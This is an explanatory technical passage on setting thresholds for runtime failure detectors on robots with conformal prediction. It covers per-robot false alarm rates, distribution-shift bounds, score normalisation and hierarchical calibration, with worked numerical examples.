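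### What the average hides about a new robot

The guarantee for a new robot limits the chance of a false alarm in the first successful rollout of a randomly chosen robot. Because that chance is averaged over robots as well as rollouts, a particular robot's false alarm rate can be above the limit.

Dunn and colleagues' simulated groups show how large the difference can be. The group means are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and observations vary around their group's mean with standard deviation 1. If each group were a robot and each observation the maximum score of a successful rollout, a threshold of 1.81 would give an average false alarm rate of 10% across robots.

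| Robot's mean score | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.2% |
| Average | 3.5% |
| One standard deviation above average | 21% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 58% |

About 30% of robots would have a false alarm rate above 10%. The owner of a new robot would have to run it to find out whether it was one of them.

Commercial robots also probably don't resemble random draws from a population. Engineers often buy a new model because it differs from their old ones, with more joints, a faster controller or better cameras. Research laboratories tend to use the same few machines. The real-robot tests of SAFE, FIPER, FAIL-Detect and SAFECAST all used Franka arms. Nine Franka arms in nine laboratories might be a reasonable sample of Franka arms in laboratories, but they would provide little evidence about a humanoid. None of the runtime-detector studies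 described so far calibrated on nine or more different robots.

The exchangeability assumption is easier to defend when every robot in the fleet is the same model. Suppose a company has 200 arms of one model at customers' sites and picks 20 at random for calibration. The arms still differ in wear, camera mounting and lighting, and the guarantee needs to cover those differences. Because the company chose the 20 at random, another arm chosen at random from the remaining 180 is exchangeable with them. The guarantee would stop applying if the company updated the policy or installed arms of a newer model.

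### A limit that doesn't assume a population

Barber and colleagues give a bound that applies even if the target robot isn't a draw from any population. It depends on the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If two robots' score distributions are identical, d is 0, and if they don't overlap at all, d is 1. For independent rollouts, with n calibration rollouts that all come from the source robot, the bound gives

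false alarm rate on the target ≤ α + (2d − d²) × n/(n + 1).

Here d compares the maximum scores of successful rollouts, so it can be small even if the two robots' images and commands are very different. For example, a harmless change of camera adds little to d if the detector ignores it.

The table applies the bound to three pairs of robots, with α = 0.1 and plenty of calibration data. In the first two pairs, both robots' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

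| Difference between source and target | d | Limit from the bound | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's mean is 0.1 standard deviations higher | 0.04 | 18% | 12% |
| Target's mean is 0.5 standard deviations higher | 0.20 | 46% | 22% |
| Robot A is the source and robot B the target | 0.91 | 109% | 95% |

For A and B the bound is correct but useless, since no false alarm rate can exceed 100%. The bound is loose partly because it covers much more general situations. When every calibration rollout comes from the same robot, a simpler argument gives a limit of α + d, because the chances of exceeding any given threshold differ by at most d. That lowers the three limits to 14%, 30% and 101%. Engineers most need to know the rate when the distributions barely overlap, but any such limit then approaches or exceeds 100%.

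Neither limit covers missed failures. With B's threshold, the false alarm rate on A is zero and both limits hold, but the detector misses every failure.

The distance d is also usually unknown. Estimating it takes successful rollouts from the target robot, which the engineer could use to set a separate threshold instead. Barber and colleagues say their method suits cases where the user already has some idea of how the data differ. For example, an engineer may know that a robot drifts slowly as its parts wear, and expect recent rollouts to be more relevant than old ones.

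For such cases, their method gives each calibration rollout a weight, which the engineer has to choose without looking at the data. Suppose 20 rollouts come from a robot very similar to the target (d = 0.05) and 100 from a less similar one (d = 0.5). With equal weights, the bound allows the false alarm rate to exceed α by 64 percentage points. Giving the less similar robot's rollouts a tenth of the weight reduces this to 30 points, and leaving them out reduces it to 9. Adding data from a less similar robot can therefore weaken the guarantee, but discarding it limits the choice of α, because the 20 remaining rollouts can't support a threshold for a false alarm rate below 4.8%.

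### Which promises normalisation can improve

When each robot has its own threshold, normalising its scores does not change which rollouts trigger the alarm, because the threshold is converted to the same new scale.

Standardising scores can help much more with a pooled threshold. For robots A and B, it would change the false alarm rates from 0% and 10% to 5% each. The formal guarantee still covers only the average rate, so robots whose score distributions have different shapes can have unequal rates.

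Normalisation can make the average false alarm rate more representative of an unseen robot, but it doesn't reduce the number of robots needed, which is still nine. In the simulated population above, suppose that converting units and dividing by each robot's typical movement reduces the standard deviation of the robots' means from 1 to 0.2. The threshold for an average false alarm rate of 10% falls from 1.81 to 1.31, which makes failures easier to detect. A robot two standard deviations above average then has a false alarm rate of 18% instead of 58%.

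Normalisation can also reduce d, which tightens the limits that don't assume a population. The engineer needs successful rollouts from the target to tell how much normalisation has reduced d.

### Keeping normalisation separate from calibration

Whether these gains are compatible with a guarantee depends on how the engineer obtains the statistics. A conversion factor from a robot's documentation preserves the guarantee because it is fixed before calibration and becomes part of the score. So does a motion scale calculated from earlier recordings, as long as the engineer calculates it the same way for every robot.

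Estimating each robot's mean from the calibration rollouts themselves is riskier. Suppose that many robots supply five successful rollouts each, and the engineer subtracts each robot's mean from its five scores before pooling them. Each calibration score pulls its robot's mean towards itself, so the adjusted calibration scores vary less than adjusted scores from new rollouts, which had no effect on the mean. If scores on each robot are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted scores have a standard deviation of 0.89 for calibration rollouts and 1.10 for new ones. A pooled threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate then gives 9% on new successful rollouts.

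The engineer can fix this by using the first five successes on each robot only to calculate its mean, and ranking the later ones to set the threshold. The later scores then vary as much as new ones, with a standard deviation of 1.10. The threshold rises from 1.47 to 1.80 above the robot's estimated mean, and the false alarm rate returns to 5%. The estimated means still contain errors, but these now affect calibration and new rollouts equally, so the threshold allows for them.

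In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) give a proof for a method that uses this kind of split. The method is for a new group that has already supplied a few observations, but too few for a useful threshold of its own. Ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction has to ignore those observations. Mallick and colleagues use half of them to adapt the score to the new group and the other half for calibration, and they set aside the same number of observations in every other group to adapt that group's score.

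Suppose that 20 robots have 50 successful rollouts each and a new robot has ten. The method works as follows:

1. It picks one of the 20 robots at random, removes it, and treats the new robot as if it would eventually have that robot's number of rollouts, 50.
2. On each of the 19 remaining robots and the new one, it uses the first five rollouts to adapt the score, for example by calculating the robot's mean.
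3. It gives each of the 20 robots the same total weight, shared among its 45 other rollouts. On the new robot, only five of those 45 exist so far, and the method treats the missing 40 as infinitely high.

The missing rollouts have a combined weight of 40/900, or 4.4%, which is the lowest false alarm rate the method can guarantee. With 20 robots and no rollouts from the new one, the lowest is 4.8%. The new robot's ten rollouts therefore hardly change the number of robots needed. They help mainly because the score now accounts for the new robot's own mean. A separate threshold set from those ten rollouts alone couldn't guarantee a rate below 9.1%.

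Mallick and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on income data from the American Community Survey, not on robots. The proof requires the new group to come from the same population as the others, so it doesn't establish whether a humanoid belongs with a set of industrial arms. It also requires the number of observations in each group to be unrelated to that group's scores. Robot data could easily break this condition. If every robot makes 50 attempts, the less reliable robots supply fewer successes, and their successful rollouts may have higher scores. An engineer can avoid this by running each calibration robot until it reaches a fixed number of successes, although this takes longest on the robots that fail most often.
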